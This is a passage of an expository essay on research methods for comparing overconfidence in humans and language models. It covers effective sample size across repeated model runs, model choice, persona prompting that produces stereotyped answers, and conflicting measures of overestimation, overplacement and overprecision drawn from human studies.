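A model's runs tend to resemble one another much more than people do. In an extreme example, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude questions from an earlier experiment with people, including how fair and how just a described person was. Claude's rating never varied on either of these two questions. All 14 comparisons between the models and people were highly significant, which is unsurprising given so little variation. More runs make such a result look stronger, even though the number of models stays the same.

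A standard formula from survey research shows how little the extra runs can contribute:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *r* is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the share of the variation that is between models. If five models each do the task 200 times and 90% of the variation is between models, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.9), or about 5.6, independent observations. Even if only half the variation is between models, they are equivalent to about 10.

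With so few models, the choice of models can decide the result. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval results, the average reasoning model was 0.7 points underconfident and the average chat model was 13.7 points overconfident, although the two types scored almost equally well. Claude Haiku 3 was overconfident by 27 points. Researchers could honestly report almost any figure in between by changing which models they test.

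Testing more models would not fully solve the problem, because it is unclear what population they should be drawn from. American adults are a definite population that a researcher can try to sample at random. The population of models could be every model on the market, the ones in common use weighted by their number of users, or only the latest from each company. Each choice makes it a different question, and a new release could change any of the answers.

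Researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person to get more variety, but this doesn't produce a sample of individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested models on predicting individual respondents' answers to two large surveys. Every model was less accurate than the study's baseline on the World Values Survey, and none was clearly better than it on the General Social Survey. The models also tied answers too closely to the group a person belonged to. For one Claude Sonnet model, this stereotyping was statistically significant for all 32 combinations of question and group in the first survey and 10 of 12 in the second.

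Xu and colleagues found that models gave stereotyped confidence estimates when told to answer as someone of a particular race, gender or age. A thousand runs with different invented identities would vary more than a thousand runs with the same prompt, but much of the variation would reflect what the model associates with each identity.

The most defensible approach is to report each model's results separately and compare each with people's. A conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra with a particular set of instructions, for example, would be narrower than one about AI in general but much easier to support.

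### When the three measures disagree

Real studies do find different answers on different measures. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measured all three kinds of overconfidence in people's ability to judge videos that might be AI-generated. Participants' average estimate of how many they had judged correctly was off by less than one percentage point, and their certainty about each video exceeded their accuracy by about one point. Yet they placed themselves almost 13 percentile points too high among the participants. The researchers concede that their measure of overprecision, which uses confidence in single judgements, can't be cleanly separated from overestimation. But even if those two are treated as one measure, the results still conflict on whether these people were overconfident.

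If Moore's measures conflict, he could combine them, but any formula would be arbitrary. Averaging the invented figures gives +0.33 for people and −0.33 for models. The models look underconfident overall, even though they are the more overprecise group, because their underestimation and underplacement outweigh their overprecision. But there is no reason one kind of error should cancel another. With three measures and five models, there would already be 15 comparisons with people, and a preregistration could at least prevent anyone from choosing the decisive one after seeing the data.

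### A comparison of young and old

Prims and Moore's research on age is the closest precedent for comparing groups on all three measures. In five studies, almost 2,000 people aged 18 to 94 guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 40 pounds in the easy version or within 3 pounds in the hard version. Participants then estimated how likely they were to have gotten each possible score, and did the same for a randomly selected participant.

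| Study | People | Overestimation, hard / easy | Overplacement, hard / easy | Correlation between age and precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | +1.35 / −1.93 | −0.29 / +0.38 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 200 | +1.18 / −3.36 | −0.51 / +0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 464 | +1.59 / −1.63 | −0.24 / +0.38 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 783 | +2.57 / −2.36 | −0.14 / +0.50 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 305 | +2.42 / −2.03 | −0.15 / +0.48 | 0.14 |

Difficulty changed overestimation by about three to five points in every study. Age had no detectable relationship with overestimation in any study, and was related to overplacement only in the fifth. But older people gave somewhat narrower belief distributions in four of the five studies, though the correlation in the second fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.11 when the first four studies were combined.

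This comparison meets two of the premises better than a comparison between people and models can. Older and younger people scored about equally well, with correlations between age and score of 0.04 or less, so difficulty could not have caused the differences in confidence. Prims and Moore also worried that older people who do online surveys might be unusually sharp, so for the fifth study they invited all 14,055 people on a business school's list of former undergraduates. Similar pressures would have selected every age group on that list, and no such list exists for models. Only 310 people gave valid responses, but the correlation between age and precision was about the same as before.

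Even under these conditions, the result for overprecision depended on the measure. In the easy version of the first study, people were underprecise about another participant's score, meaning they were much less sure than they should have been. The variance of their belief distributions averaged 2.76, while the true variance was 1.07. But the same people were overprecise about their own scores. They gave an average probability of 46% to the score they thought they had most likely achieved, and only 18% of them had achieved it.

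In later studies, people estimated the area of an irregular shape by giving ranges that were meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer. The ranges contained it between 20% and 39% of the time, which is severe overprecision, but their width was unrelated to age. So older people were more certain than younger people when they gave probabilities, but not when they gave ranges. Prims and Moore call the weak agreement between measures of overprecision "downright embarrassing".

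Their results also show that a ranking can mislead. Everyone's belief distributions for others' scores tended to be too wide, so older people's narrower distributions were better calibrated on this measure. Calling older people "more overprecise" would have obscured that. A ranking of October's results could mislead in the same way if people turned out to be underprecise and models about right.

### Whether overconfidence is a lasting trait

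Calling someone overconfident suggests that they will also be overconfident at other times and on other tasks. Li and colleagues tested whether this is true of people. About 400 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed ten weights. After each task they estimated their own score, the average score, and how everyone's scores were distributed.

People who overestimated their scores on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement, and it was not much higher when some participants repeated the study ten months later. The researchers suggest that overconfidence depends more on the situation and on how researchers ask about it than on a person's traits.

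Overprecision was much more consistent across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.68. But the measure compares each person's distribution with the same true distribution of scores, so the correlation only shows that people who spread their probabilities widely on one task also did so on the next. That could reflect a lasting level of certainty or just a habit of moving the sliders in a certain way. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because different measures of certainty agreed only very weakly.

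These correlations concern differences between individuals, so people and models might still differ consistently even if no person were consistently more overconfident than another. But the task also had a large effect on the group average. The same fans underestimated their scores on the puzzles by 0.18 points and overestimated them on the weights by 3.56. That difference is about four times the gap of 0.9 between people and models in the invented result, so a single task is weak evidence of which group is generally more overconfident.

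Other psychologists believe there is a general tendency toward overconfidence but researchers have measured it badly. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, argue that the usual measures mix confidence with skill, so they designed the blurred-image task to separate the two. Each image appears for a fraction of a second, so people have almost no basis for judging how they did, and differences between their estimates should reflect how confident they are in general. In the first two studies, estimated and actual scores correlated at only −0.17 and −0.02. People who gave higher estimates were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. Binnendyk and Pennycook also cite research by Lawson and colleagues in which all three kinds of overconfidence were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.59.

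Their approach could help compare people and models, because a task that gives neither group any useful sense of its performance would remove one source of unequal estimates. *Family Feud* questions with several almost equally popular answers might come close. But such a task measures what respondents say when they have no basis for an estimate. For a model, that could be little more than a default figure learned in training, which might not predict its confidence on questions it can partly answer.

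When Li and colleagues used the blurred images, participants got about 6.5 out of 10 right but thought they had got only 4.4, fewer than they could have expected from tossing a coin. So this result doesn't show that people generally overestimate themselves, either.
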